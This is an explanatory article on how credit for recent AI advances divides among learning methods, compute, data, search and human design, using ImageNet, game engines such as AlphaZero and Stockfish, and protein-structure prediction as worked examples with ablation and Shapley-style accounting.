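# How far machine learning explains recent breakthroughs in AI

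## How credit for a gain in AI is divided, with image recognition as the example

Machine learning builds a computer system by adjusting its internal numbers to fit data or feedback, instead of having programmers write the rules by hand. In most accounts of recent AI, it gets the credit for the field's large advances since 2012, including systems that name the objects in photographs, win at Go, predict the shapes of proteins, write software and prove theorems. These systems all depend on machine learning, but they also depend on faster chips, larger collections of data, parts programmed in the ordinary way and people who steered the work, so the phrase "machine learning did it" can refer to almost any mixture of these.

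How the credit is divided matters in practice, because people who attribute most of the progress to new methods rather than to chips will expect it to continue through a chip shortage. Image recognition is a good first example because research groups competed on it publicly for years using the same pictures, and researchers later tried to measure where the gains came from.

### What training does

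A neural network is a mathematical function made of many small ones, called neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs, applies a simple fixed formula and passes the result to the next layer. Training adjusts the weights. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* gives the example of a network that reads handwritten digits. Its inputs are the brightness values of the pixels, and its outputs are ten probabilities, one for each digit.

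Training starts from random weights, so the first outputs are nonsense. A training program feeds in an example, compares the output with the correct label, and changes every weight slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller. With L for the error, w for a weight and η for a small step size, the change is

w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

The hard part is finding ∂L/∂w for a weight deep inside the network, because changing it affects every later layer. Backpropagation, which David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised in 1986, starts at the last layer and works backwards one layer at a time, using the chain rule of calculus. A single training step changes little, but after enough examples the network gives a high probability to "2" when the picture shows a 2, even though nobody wrote a rule about what a 2 looks like.

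### Six places a gain can come from

The learning method covers how the neurons connect, what counts as an error, and how the training program changes the weights. Language models, for example, first go through pretraining, a very broad stage in which they learn to predict text. Many then go through reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. When an automatic check of the answer supplies the reward, researchers call the rewards verifiable. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to produce a model, measured in FLOPs. One FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as an addition or a multiplication. Data means the examples used in training, and their quality matters as well as their number.

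Method, training compute and data contribute before anyone uses the system. Search contributes later, when the running system tries many candidate moves, answers or programs and keeps the best. This search requires run-time compute, the operations a finished system performs to work out an answer.

Hand-built components are parts whose rules people wrote, such as the rules of a game, a formula from physics or a proof checker. One proof checker is Lean, a programming language that verifies each step of a mathematical proof and has a shared library of results called mathlib. Hand-built components also include the ordinary software around a model, which engineers call a harness or scaffold and which gives the model tools, memory, instructions and a loop to work in. A system that combines a learned network with explicit symbols and rules is called neurosymbolic. Human guidance is what people do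 for a particular result: labelling examples, choosing the problem, adjusting settings during a run and picking out promising outputs.

The categories used to divide credit overlap. A labelled photograph is data, but somebody had to label it. Better data is also often counted as better method. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI progress, argues in its *Gradient Updates* newsletter (2026) that much of what researchers report as "algorithmic progress" may come from improved training data.

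### Necessary, sufficient, or improved

The claim that machine learning explains a breakthrough can mean three different things. It can mean that learning was necessary, so nobody could have got the result from hand-written rules. It can mean that learning was sufficient, so it would have produced the result without hand-built parts, search or human steering. Or it can mean that the improvement came from better learning methods rather than from applying more compute or data to an existing method.

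A yes to any of these questions leaves the others open. A field of wheat needs seed, but seed alone is not enough, and fertiliser may double the yield from the same seed. The long dispute over whether learning alone is enough for general intelligence is about sufficiency. The measurements people quote in it are mostly about improvement, which is one reason the two sides so often misunderstand each other.

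### ImageNet, graphics chips and AlexNet

In 2007 Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist then at Princeton, set out to collect labelled photographs of every common kind of object. Her previous dataset had 9,000 images. The new one, ImageNet, grew to about 14 million, in nearly 22,000 categories. Li and her student Jia Deng calculated that undergraduates would need more than 18 years to label the images. Using workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, cut that to two years, with three people looking at each picture.

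From 2010, Li and colleagues ran a yearly contest on part of the collection, with 1,000 categories and roughly 1.2 million training images. The usual score was top-5 error, the share of test images for which the right label is not among a system's five best guesses. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) lists the results by team. The winning error was 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011.

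Those early winners already used machine learning, but only for the last step. Formulas designed by experts, such as SIFT and Fisher vectors, turned each picture into a fixed list of numbers describing its edges and textures, and a learned classifier then assigned each list to a category. As Dive into Deep Learning's *AlexNet and Learned Image Representations* explains, training adjusted only the classifier, so progress depended on people designing better formulas.

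In 2012 Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, of the University of Toronto, entered a network that worked from raw pixels and learned every stage. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012, reprinted with a new prologue in 2017) reports a top-5 error of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. The network, soon named AlexNet, had eight layers and 60 million weights. It was a convolutional network, meaning that it applied the same small pattern detectors at every position in the picture. According to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), the winning error fell to 6.7% in 2014, 3.57% in 2015 and 2.25% in 2017, compared with about 5% for a trained human. The organisers then retired the classification track.

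The usual account is that AlexNet's success required a deep network, ImageNet's data and graphics chips together, and the record of those years supports it fairly well. Teams without a deep network had ImageNet for two years and improved only slowly. Some of them also had graphics chips. The University of Amsterdam's group used one to train the classifier in its winning 2011 entry for locating objects, but its error rate for naming them that year was 31.0%. Without the data, a network of AlexNet's size would have memorised its training pictures, a failure known as overfitting. Krizhevsky and colleagues had this problem even with 1.2 million images. To reduce it, they trained on randomly shifted and mirrored copies and used dropout, which switches off a random half of the neurons in some layers at each training step.

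As for the chips, the arithmetic is short. One picture takes about 10⁹ multiply-and-add steps, each of which counts as two operations. Working out the weight changes costs twice as much again as producing the output, which brings in a factor of three. With 1.2 million pictures and 90 passes through them,

10⁹ × 2 × 3 × 1.2 million × 90 ≈ 6.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP

The two gaming cards that Krizhevsky used could each do about 1.6 trillion operations a second, against 0.2 trillion for an ordinary processor of the time. Training took five to six days. Dive into Deep Learning estimates that it would have taken well over a month on a processor, which is slow but possible. (Understanding AI gives a speed-up of "hundreds of times", which looks too high beside these figures.) So the chips were probably necessary in a weaker sense than the data was. They let three people try many versions of a network that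 others could have trained once on ordinary processors.

People close to the events divide the credit differently. Krizhevsky and colleagues later called the dataset "the essential missing ingredient". In *Nature of progress in Deep Learning*, Andrej Karpathy, a co-author of the contest's official history, is inclined to thank the thousands of engineers who made chips faster, hard drives bigger and Mechanical Turk available, and he credits the Toronto team with the "final assembly". The history of the method gives his view some support. Yann LeCun had trained convolutional networks with backpropagation since 1989, and his 1998 version had seven layers and 60,000 weights. AlexNet's method was new compared with that of the 2011 contest winner, but it was largely LeCun's method with a thousand times as many weights.

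Learning from raw pixels was necessary in practice for the gain in image recognition, since no hand-designed system came close and almost every team had switched by 2014. It was not sufficient on its own, because it relied on a vast amount of human labelling and on a convolutional design with a built-in assumption that a pattern means much the same wherever it appears in a picture. Whether better learning methods produced the jump depends on which older system is used for comparison.

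### Taking a system apart

The most direct way to find out what a component contributes is an ablation, in which researchers remove or swap the component, train the network again, and measure how much performance changes. Krizhevsky and colleagues did several. When they removed any one of the middle convolutional layers, top-1 accuracy (the share of pictures for which the network's single best guess is right) fell by about 2 percentage points. It fell by 1.7 points when they halved the number of detectors in each convolutional layer so that the network fitted on one graphics card. Evening out the activity of neighbouring neurons added 1.4 points, randomly changing the colour of the training pictures added a little over 1, and changing how the network summarises neighbouring positions added only 0.4.

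None of these is nearly as large as the gap to the runner-up. The paper reports that a single network had a top-5 error of 18.2% in the contest. Averaging the guesses of five such networks lowered the error to 16.4%, and adding two more that had first trained on the full ImageNet collection of 15 million pictures lowered it to the winning 15.3%. Of the 10.9 points between AlexNet and the second-placed team, one learned network therefore accounts for 8.0, averaging for 1.8, and the two extra networks with their additional data for 1.1. The single network's score also relied on averaging its results over ten crops of each picture, which lowered the error by 1.3 points on the 2010 test set.

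Ablations are limited because each one measures a part's effect only when all the other parts are present. Dropout, for example, matters a great deal in a network with 60 million weights but might be useless or harmful in a tiny one. Ablation results therefore need not add up to the total gain, and usually don't.

### Compute as a common currency

An ablation gives its answer in points on one test, and a point on one test may be much harder to win than a point on another. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, convert such answers into training compute. Their measure, the compute-equivalent gain, takes four steps:

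1. Train a model with the old method and an amount of compute C, and record its performance p.
2. Record the performance p* of a model with the new method and the same C.
3. Estimate C′, the training compute with which the old method would reach p*.
4. Divide: the compute-equivalent gain is C′/C.

If the old method would need five times the compute to match the new one, the gain is 5. The measure works for hand-built tools as well as for learning methods. Toolformer is a fairly small language model trained to call a calculator, a search engine and a calendar. On tests of facts, arithmetic and dates, it beat a model with about 20 times its training compute, so its gain on those tests is above 20. A calculator helps with arithmetic, whereas extra training compute tends to help with nearly every task, so this result doesn't show that a calculator is as useful as 20 times the compute in general.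 Davidson and colleagues treat the measure as rough.

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the compute-equivalent gain of the methods and data in use. If a laboratory trains a model with 100 units of compute and a method with a gain of 3, it has 300 units of effective compute, so the model performs as well as one trained with the old method using 300 units.

In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) retrained well-known later image-recognition networks and counted how much compute each needed to match AlexNet, which dates from 2012. By 2019 the best needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet had, a halving every 16 months. Falling hardware costs over the same years would have given a factor of about 11. Part of the 44-fold gain came from AlexNet having been trained for longer than necessary. If Krizhevsky had stopped after 62 passes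 through the pictures instead of 90, the factor would have been 30.

Credit is easiest to divide when a new method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale, but often it doesn't. A scale-dependent improvement is a change of method whose compute-equivalent gain grows as training compute grows. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) gives an example from image recognition. Karpathy shrank a vision transformer, a newer kind of network that does very well at large scale, until it used no more compute than LeCun's 1989 digit reader, and it performed worse than the older design. An engineer with a 1989 computer would have had good reason to reject it. When a method helps only at large scale, the gain depends on both the method and the compute, so dividing the credit between them requires some rule.

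### Splitting a joint gain

Suppose an old system scores 10 on a test. A new method alone raises the score to 15, more compute alone raises it to 20, and both together raise it to 60. The total gain is 50 points, and how much credit each cause gets depends on which is added first.

| Order of adding | Credit to the method | Credit to compute |
|---|---|---|
| Method, then compute | 15 − 10 = 5 | 60 − 15 = 45 |
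| Compute, then method | 60 − 20 = 40 | 20 − 10 = 10 |
| Average | 22.5 | 27.5 |

A Shapley decomposition, which comes from the theory of cooperative games, takes the average. With n causes there are n! possible orders, and the share of cause i is

φᵢ = (1/n!) × the sum, over all orders, of (score just after adding i − score just before)

The shares always add up to the whole gain, here 22.5 + 27.5 = 50, and two causes that contribute identically get identical shares. The inventor of the new method can still truthfully say that it added 40 points, and the seller of the chips can truthfully say that they added 45, even though the two claims total 85 points and the whole gain was 50.

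The method alone adds 5 points and the compute alone adds 10, so 35 of the 50 points appear only when the two are combined. The averaging in the Shapley rule splits those 35 points equally between them. This is a sensible convention for people who must publish one number, but no experiment could show that a different split was the true one.

Causes can also overlap. Karpathy's rebuilt version of the 1989 digit reader made 82 mistakes on about 2,000 test digits. Modern training methods, with a longer run, cut the mistakes to 32. About seven times as many training images, also with a longer run, cut them to 54. Combining the methods with the extra images cut them to 24. Each cause adds less when it comes last because the two remove many of the same mistakes. The Shapley shares of the 58 avoided mistakes are 40 for the methods and 18 for the data.

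### Compute, methods and data after AlexNet

Erdil and Besiroglu applied this rule to image classifiers published between 2012 and 2022. Their work is now dated, but it is still a clear example of how researchers arrive at a claim like "half of the progress came from algorithms".

They could not run the experiment that the rule calls for. Nobody has trained every old design with modern compute, or every modern design with the compute of 2012. They collected 124 published systems instead, estimated the training compute of each from its design and the length of its training, and fitted a formula that predicts accuracy on ImageNet from three things: compute, number of training images, and year of publication. In simplified form,

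accuracy ≈ σ(C) × σ(D)

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. C rises with the logarithm of compute and with the year, and D rises with the logarithm of the number of images and with the year. Because the two factors multiply, plenty of compute cannot fully make up for a shortage of data. The year stands in for the quality of methods, so whatever raised accuracy over time without showing up as more compute or more pictures counts as "algorithmic progress".

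The fitted formula then estimates scores for combinations that never existed, such as 2012 methods with 2022 compute. Shapley averaging uses these scores to divide the credit, averaging the gain from each of the three causes over the six orders in which they can be added. Epoch AI, where both authors worked, summarized the result as roughly 45% from compute, 45% from better algorithms and 10% from data. Most of the algorithmic share came from using compute more efficiently, and very little came from using data more efficiently.

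The same fit also gives the speed of improvement. A year of better methods raised C by 0.159, and a rise of one unit in the natural logarithm of compute raised it by 0.154, so a year of better methods was worth slightly more than one such unit, or a bit under three times the compute. Repeated refitting on resampled data gave an estimate that the compute needed for a given accuracy halved every nine months, with a 95% interval from 4 to 25 months. That interval is wide, since halving every 4 months means methods improve eightfold in a year, while halving every 25 months means they improve by a factor of 1.4. The paper attributes the width to a small dataset, to quite different settings of the formula fitting it almost equally well, and to the need to assume a constant pace of improvement because the data could not reveal anything finer.

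Hernandez and Brown's estimate of 16 months lies inside the interval, and part of the difference between the two estimates comes from the choice of accuracy target. AlexNet's accuracy is low by later standards, and an old design can reach a low target with some extra compute, which makes new methods look less valuable. If the target is near the best recent accuracy, an old design may need an enormous amount of compute or never get there, so new methods seem to explain nearly all of the gain. In Erdil and Besiroglu's formula, the halving time drops from 7.7 months for 60% accuracy to 0.7 months for 88%.

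The shares vary just as much with the choice of systems. ResNet50 and ResNeXt-101 are convolutional networks from the years soon after AlexNet. BiT-L and ViT-e came later and were trained on far larger image collections.

| Comparison | Algorithms | Compute | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet to ResNeXt-101 | 70.6% | 29.3% | no change |
| AlexNet to ResNet50 | 64.9% | 35.1% | no change |
| AlexNet to ViT-e | 41.6% | 43.6% | 14.8% |
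| ResNet50 to ViT-e | 34.1% | 40.9% | 25.0% |
| ResNeXt-101 to BiT-L | 24.9% | 49.8% | 25.4% |

The share of credit given to algorithms ranges from a quarter to seven tenths, depending on the row. Some of this variation comes from differences in training data. In the first two rows the later network had no more training pictures than AlexNet, so none of the gain could be credited to data, but BiT-L and ViT-e had far more, so in their rows some of it could be. Some of the variation also reflects a real change, from a period when network design improved quickly to one when budgets grew faster than designs improved. The 45–45–10 split describes the long comparisons that start from AlexNet, and it fits none of the shorter ones well. Epoch AI's newsletter reports the same problem, with even wider error bars, for attempts to divide the credit for progress in language models.

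The choice of starting point also determines which gains a decomposition can measure. Every row in the table starts with a network that already learned its features from raw pixels, so the 45% credited to algorithms reflects improvements on earlier learning methods. It excludes the leap of 2012, when learned features replaced hand-designed ones, because that came before the starting point.

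## Board games: learned judgement and search

In 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, with hardly any machine learning. It looked ahead through millions of positions and scored them with an evaluation function, a formula that programmers and chess experts had written. Twenty years later a program that began with random moves and learned only from its own games beat the best engine of Deep Blue's kind. Learning's contribution is easier to isolate here than in image recognition, because judging a position and looking ahead are separate parts of a game program. Researchers can switch off the lookahead and measure how well the rest plays.

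### Tree search

A game program looks ahead by building a tree, with the current position as the root and each legal move or reply leading to a new position. John von Neumann described the basic rule, minimax, in 1928, and Claude Shannon later adapted it to chess, as *Learning to Plan via Supervised Contrastive Learning and Strategic Interpolation* (2025) recounts. The program stops at some depth, scores the positions there, and works back to the root, assuming that each side picks its best move.

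Suppose White can play A or B. After A, Black's two replies lead to scores for White of +3 and −5. After B, they lead to +1 and 0. Black will choose the reply that is worse for White, so A is worth −5 and B is worth 0. White should play B, even though the highest score, +3, is only possible after A.

Alpha-beta search reaches the same answer with less work. If the program has already found that B is worth 0, it can drop A as soon as it sees the reply worth −5, because A is then worth at most −5. Deep Blue and early versions of Stockfish, a free chess engine, worked this way. Their weak point was the formula. As *Latent Planning via Embedding Arithmetic* (2025) explains, its designers' mastery of chess limited how good the formula could be.

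The approach failed in Go. The board has 361 points, so there are about 17 billion ways to play the first four moves, compared with fewer than a million for four moves in a chess position with 30 legal moves a turn. No one could write a good formula for judging who is ahead, either. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning in games, no scientist found heuristics that worked, and programs had to learn the knowledge instead.

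### How AlphaGo and its successors work

AlphaGo, from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, used two neural networks in place of the formula. A policy network gave each possible move a probability, and a value network estimated who would win. DeepMind first trained the policy network to predict the moves of human experts, then improved it by reinforcement learning. The value network learned from games that the policy network played against itself. AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, in October 2015. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, 4–1.

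The next version, AlphaGo Zero, was simpler and stronger. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, published in *Nature* in 2017, describe a single network that takes in the board and produces both the move probabilities p and a value v. A procedure called Monte Carlo tree search uses that network to decide where to look. It grows the tree unevenly, one simulation at a time:

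1. Starting from the current position, follow the most promising move at each step until the path leaves the tree.
2. Run the network once on the new position to get p and v, and add the position to the tree.
3. Go back along the path and update the average value of every move on it.

The "most promising" move is the one with the largest

Q + c · P · √(total visits) / (1 + N)

where Q is the move's average value so far, P is the probability the network first gave it, N is the number of times the search has tried it, and c is a constant. Take c = 1 and a position with 100 visits. One move has Q = 0.50, P = 0.5 and 80 visits, so its total is about 0.56. Another has Q = 0.45, P = 0.2 and only 4 visits, and its total is 0.85. The next simulation tries the second move, which looks slightly worse but has had little attention. When the simulations run out, the program plays the move with the most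 visits.

Self-play turns this search into a source of training data. The network starts with random weights and plays against itself, searching before every move. Each position then gives a training example with two labels: π, the search's final probability for each move, and z, which is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if not. Training adjusts the weights to reduce

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) · log p(a)

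plus a small penalty on large weights. The first term pulls the network's value towards the actual result, and the second pulls its move probabilities towards those of the search. Because the search usually picks better moves than the network's first guess, the network improves, and the next round of searching starts from a better guide.

The first run took three days and 4.9 million games, with 1,600 simulations for each move. The resulting program beat the version that had defeated Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0, using 4 of Google's neural-network chips where the older version used 48. It did not need human games. When Silver and colleagues trained the same network design on expert games, that network predicted experts' moves better, but the self-taught player was beating it within a day of training.

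Later in 2017, AlphaZero applied almost the same program to chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. It beat the chess program Stockfish because its better judgement of positions made up for a search nearly 900 times slower. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that AlphaZero examined 80,000 positions a second and Stockfish 70 million. DeepMind has since applied the method to mathematical proof in AlphaProof.

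### What people still supplied

"Without human knowledge" means without human knowledge of how to play well. Silver and colleagues list the knowledge they did build in. The program had the complete rules, which it used to work out the position after each simulated move and to score finished games. The network's input had the shape of a 19 × 19 board, and training used the fact that a Go position is equivalent when rotated or reflected. AlphaZero did not use this symmetry. People also designed the tree search and the training loop, and took the network's design from image recognition.

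Having the rules is a large advantage, because a program can use them to play millions of games with only computing power and know the result of each for certain. Most practical problems have no such simulator.

DeepMind's MuZero, published in 2020, used a network that learned to predict the consequences of a move. Its tree search ran on those predictions instead of on programmed rules. MuZero matched AlphaZero at the three board games and also learned Atari video games. It still relied on the real game to determine which moves were legal in the position on the board and who had won, and programmers still wrote the search procedure.

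### AlphaGo Zero with its search switched off

For the ablation, Silver and colleagues used a larger AlphaGo Zero that had trained for 40 days on 29 million games. They let the network play its single most probable move, with no lookahead, and rated it alongside the full program and its predecessors. The ratings are on the Elo scale, where a gap of d points predicts that the stronger side will score

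1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

of the available points, with a draw counting as half. The raw network reached 3,055. With five seconds of search per move, the same network reached 5,185.

| Stronger side | Weaker side | Gap in Elo | Predicted score of the stronger side |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan (beat Fan Hui) | Raw network | 89 | 63% |
| AlphaGo Zero | AlphaGo Master | 327 | 87% |
| AlphaGo Lee (beat Lee Sedol) | Raw network | 684 | 98% |
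| AlphaGo Zero | Raw network | 2,130 | 99.9995% |

The raw network is a strong player even without search. It would be expected to win more than a third of its games against AlphaGo Fan, which ran a search on 176 graphics chips, but only about one game in 200,000 against its own full version, which adds search.

The figure of 200,000 games is inferred from results along a chain of opponents of intermediate strength, not from direct play. The Elo system assumes that rating differences add up along such a chain, which isn't true in some games. The ratings do predict results well across a smaller gap. AlphaGo Master, a version that started from human games, beat top professionals 60–0 online. The ratings in the table imply that AlphaGo Zero would score 87% against it, and AlphaGo Zero won 89 games of a 100-game match with longer thinking times.

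The 2,130 points gained from search cannot be cleanly separated from the contribution of learning, because each depends on the other. The network learned its moves by imitating the search, so its own 3,055 points already rely on a great deal of searching done during training. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) note in *Chessformer* that generating the training games takes by far the most compute of any part of the AlphaZero process, because each position typically requires hundreds of runs of the network. Much of the training compute is therefore spent on search. Search also depends on learning. When guided by an untrained network, the same search plays at random, which is how each training run began. The 2,130 points are the gain when search is added last, and as with AlexNet's methods and chips, adding the parts in a different order would give a different figure.

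The network's design also affected playing strength. Trained on the same games, a residual network, which has shortcut connections between its layers, scored over 600 points higher than the older convolutional design. Merging the policy and value networks into one added about another 600 points.

### Chess without search

A large enough network might be able to play well without searching, if it can learn in training what a search would find. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024), a DeepMind paper first titled *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*, tested this idea. The researchers took 10 million human games from the website Lichess and used Stockfish 16 to estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position, with 50 milliseconds for each move. This produced 15.3 billion labelled moves. They then trained a transformer,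 the kind of network behind language models, with 270 million weights to predict these estimates. To play, the program runs the network once for each legal move and picks the move with the highest predicted chance of winning.

The DeepMind network reached a Lichess blitz rating of 2,895 against humans. Memory cannot explain this, since almost every game soon reaches positions that were not in the training data. But its rating against other programs was only 2,299. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that the two pools of players may not be comparable, and that programs punish its occasional tactical mistakes more than people do. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, decline to call any such network a "grandmaster" because nobody has tested one in slow games. In Chess960, which shuffles the starting positions of the pieces, the network's play drops towards amateur level,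 according to *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025). This suggests that its judgement relies on familiar kinds of position.

A more basic objection is that the labels came from Stockfish, a search engine, which took the equivalent of 8,864 days on one processor to produce them. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), from the team behind the open-source engine Leela Chess Zero, describes the work as distilling a search-based algorithm into a transformer. The experiment moved most of the search from the game to the preparation of the data. In overwhelmingly won positions, the network sometimes switched between winning plans without completing one, so Ruoss and colleagues had Stockfish confirm the win and choose among the network's top five moves.

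The same paper compares several engines with and without search, including Leela, a recreation of AlphaZero. "First choice" means playing the move the network gives the highest probability, and "best value" means trying each legal move and playing the one with the best predicted result.

| Engine | First choice | Best value | With search |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1,777 | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2,292 | 2,418 | 2,858 |
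| Ruoss and colleagues' largest network | – | 2,299 | – |
| Stockfish 16, as used for the labels | – | – | 2,711 |

A search of only 400 simulations raises Leela's rating 440 Elo points above its better score without search, enough to score about 93% against an opponent it would otherwise only match. The transformer is rated 412 points below Stockfish, its teacher, which could expect to score about 91% against it. Ruoss and colleagues could not say whether more scale would close the gap.

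Newer searchless networks have narrowed the gap slightly. Monroe and colleagues designed a transformer to fit the geometry of the chessboard, with one input for each square and a component that adapts to how pieces move. On a rating scale that fixes the DeepMind network at 2,299, their network reaches 2,374 when it plays the move it ranks first and 2,466 when it plays the move with the highest estimated value. The first method uses 7.6 billion operations a move, against 427 billion for DeepMind's network. Monroe and colleagues' network too learned from games that Leela had played with search.

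Miłosz and colleagues tried to go beyond imitation by training a released Leela network further through self-play, with no search at any stage. Its accuracy on chess puzzles rose from 93.9% to 94.9%, while its playing strength stayed level or rose slightly. A version they trained on puzzles alone became better at puzzles but about 260 Elo points worse at chess. These runs lasted only about two thousand training steps and started from a network already trained with search, so they do not show how far self-play without search could take an untrained network.

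### An exchange rate in the game of Hex

Training compute and run-time compute can partly replace each other, and *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured how much of one makes up for a given reduction in the other. Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks to play Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing pieces on a diamond-shaped board and the first to connect their own two sides wins. The boards ranged from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9. He saved copies of the networks during training and had the copies play one another. An existing program plays these small boards perfectly, so he could rate the copies relative to perfect play.

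Over the range where compute made a difference, ten times as much training compute added about 500 Elo points. A player with twice its opponent's compute won roughly two games in three. Jones then varied the size of the search on the 9 × 9 board from one position to 512. For the same strength, each tenfold increase in training compute replaced about a fifteenfold increase in run-time compute.

At Jones's rate, 10 times the training compute makes up for examining one-fifteenth as many positions. A player with 100 times the training compute could therefore examine one position before each move and match a player that examines 225. The extra training is cheaper only if the program will play enough moves, because its owner pays for training once and for search at every move. Developers of language models face the same choice between more training and longer reasoning before each answer.

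Extra training can reduce run-time compute only until the player searches a single position. Even then, the player's skill depends on search, because all of Jones's networks trained on games played with a 64-position search. Hex on small boards is also a simple game, and the 10-for-15 exchange rate may not hold elsewhere, though *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports that strength grows with training compute in a similar way in Connect Four and Pentago.

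### Why Stockfish took a network and kept its search

After Stockfish lost to AlphaZero, its developers continued to improve it by hand, trying changes and keeping those that won test games. Two years later, they rated version 11, which still had a hand-written evaluation, 150 Elo points above the version that had lost.

In August 2020 Stockfish's developers added a learned evaluation called NNUE, for "efficiently updatable neural network", which came from computer shogi. Most chess moves change only one or two pieces, so the program can adjust the network's previous sums instead of recomputing everything, and an ordinary processor can do this very quickly. Speed matters because alpha-beta search needs scores for millions of positions. A larger network would evaluate each position better but leave time for far fewer. Even this small network halved Stockfish's speed, to about 50 million positions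 a second, but that was still 500 times Leela's speed, according to Chess.com's *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement*.

Stockfish's switch from a hand-written evaluation formula to a neural network came close to isolating the effect of learned judgement, because the search stayed the same. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* reports 60,000 fast games between the two versions. The learned version won 24,193 and lost 8,543, a score of 63% and a gain of 93 Elo points. Another 40,000 games, with more time and eight processor threads, showed a gain of 89 points. Both versions had equal time on the clock, so these gains already account for the network being slower. Stockfish 12, which also included other tuning, was about 130 points stronger than version 11, according to Chess.com's *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger*. The developers deleted the hand-written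 formula in August 2023. By then it was about 250 points weaker than the network, according to Stockfish's documentation, quoted in the Lichess post *SF wiki exploration*.

Human judgement still shaped the first networks. They learned from scores that Stockfish had produced by searching to a moderate depth, and Ruoss and colleagues point out that those scores rested on human chess heuristics. In effect, the networks condensed the old formula and some moves of lookahead into one quick estimate. The source of the scores has since changed. The developers of Stockfish 18, released in January 2026, could draw on more than 100 billion positions that Leela had evaluated. For version 19, released in September, Stockfish's team rescored all its training positions with a Leela network, so much of the engine's judgement now comes from Leela's self-play.

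Better judgement and search can also correct the same mistakes. Without search, Monroe and colleagues' transformer is about 300 Elo points stronger than an older Leela network of similar size when both choose the move with the highest estimated value. Inside Leela's full search, the advantage is only a little over 100 points. The two figures come from different tests, and Elo gaps tend to shrink among very strong engines because they draw so often. Still, a smaller advantage is what one would expect if search was already correcting some of the older network's errors.

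Leela with the new network won several knockout and short-format tournaments against fields that included Stockfish. But Chessdom's *Stockfish dominates TCEC Superfinal, wins the title for the 18th time* reports that Stockfish beat Leela by 57.5 to 42.5 in the Season 28 final of the main engine championship. Stockfish also won Season 29 in 2026 by beating another engine, Reckless, and it can now search over 500 million positions a second on the best hardware. The best searchless network in Monroe and colleagues' tests was rated 2,466, about 470 points below the rating that Ruoss and colleagues measured for the older Stockfish 16 with a second and a half per position. In chess, learning has replaced the judgement that Deep Blue's designers wrote by hand, but search still adds strength that no network has matched on its own.

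## Protein structure: what AlphaFold took from data and biology

A protein is a chain of amino acids, typically a few hundred long, that folds into a three-dimensional shape. Biologists want to know the shape because it largely determines what the protein does, but measuring it in a laboratory takes months or years. The sequence of amino acids is much easier to obtain. In 1961 the biochemist Christian Anfinsen showed that the sequence encodes the shape, so a program could in principle work out the shape from the sequence.

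Proteins have no equivalent of the self-play that gave AlphaGo Zero its training data. Programs can simulate the forces between atoms, but Bouatta, Sorger and AlQuraishi (2021) note in *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2* that these simulations can fold only proteins of up to about 80 amino acids. The structures of larger proteins have to come from laboratory experiments.

Evolution offers further clues. Suppose the amino acids at positions 12 and 80 touch in the folded protein. A mutation that makes one of them larger may stop the protein working unless the other becomes smaller, so across many species the two positions tend to change together. A program that finds such a pair in the sequences of related proteins can predict that the two positions are close in space.

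### The CASP contest

Since 1994 researchers have tested prediction programs every two years in a blind contest called CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction. *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment* describes the procedure. Laboratories give the organisers unpublished structures, competitors receive only the sequences, and independent assessors compare the predictions with the measured structures.

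The main score, as *Implications of AlphaFold2 for crystallographic phasing by molecular replacement* defines it, is

GDT_TS = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

where P₁ is the percentage of amino acids whose predicted position is within 1 ångström of the measured one, P₂ the percentage within 2, and so on. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, and a carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide. According to Bouatta and colleagues, a score of 70 means that the overall shape is right, 90 that the atomic details are right too, and more than 95 that the prediction is as accurate as an experiment. They give these median scores for the best system in each year, where the hardest targets are proteins with no detectable relation to any known structure:

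| Contest | Best system | Hardest targets | All targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| CASP12 (2016) | – | about 40 | – |
| CASP13 (2018) | AlphaFold | 58.9 | 68.5 |
| CASP14 (2020) | AlphaFold 2 | 87 | 92.4 |

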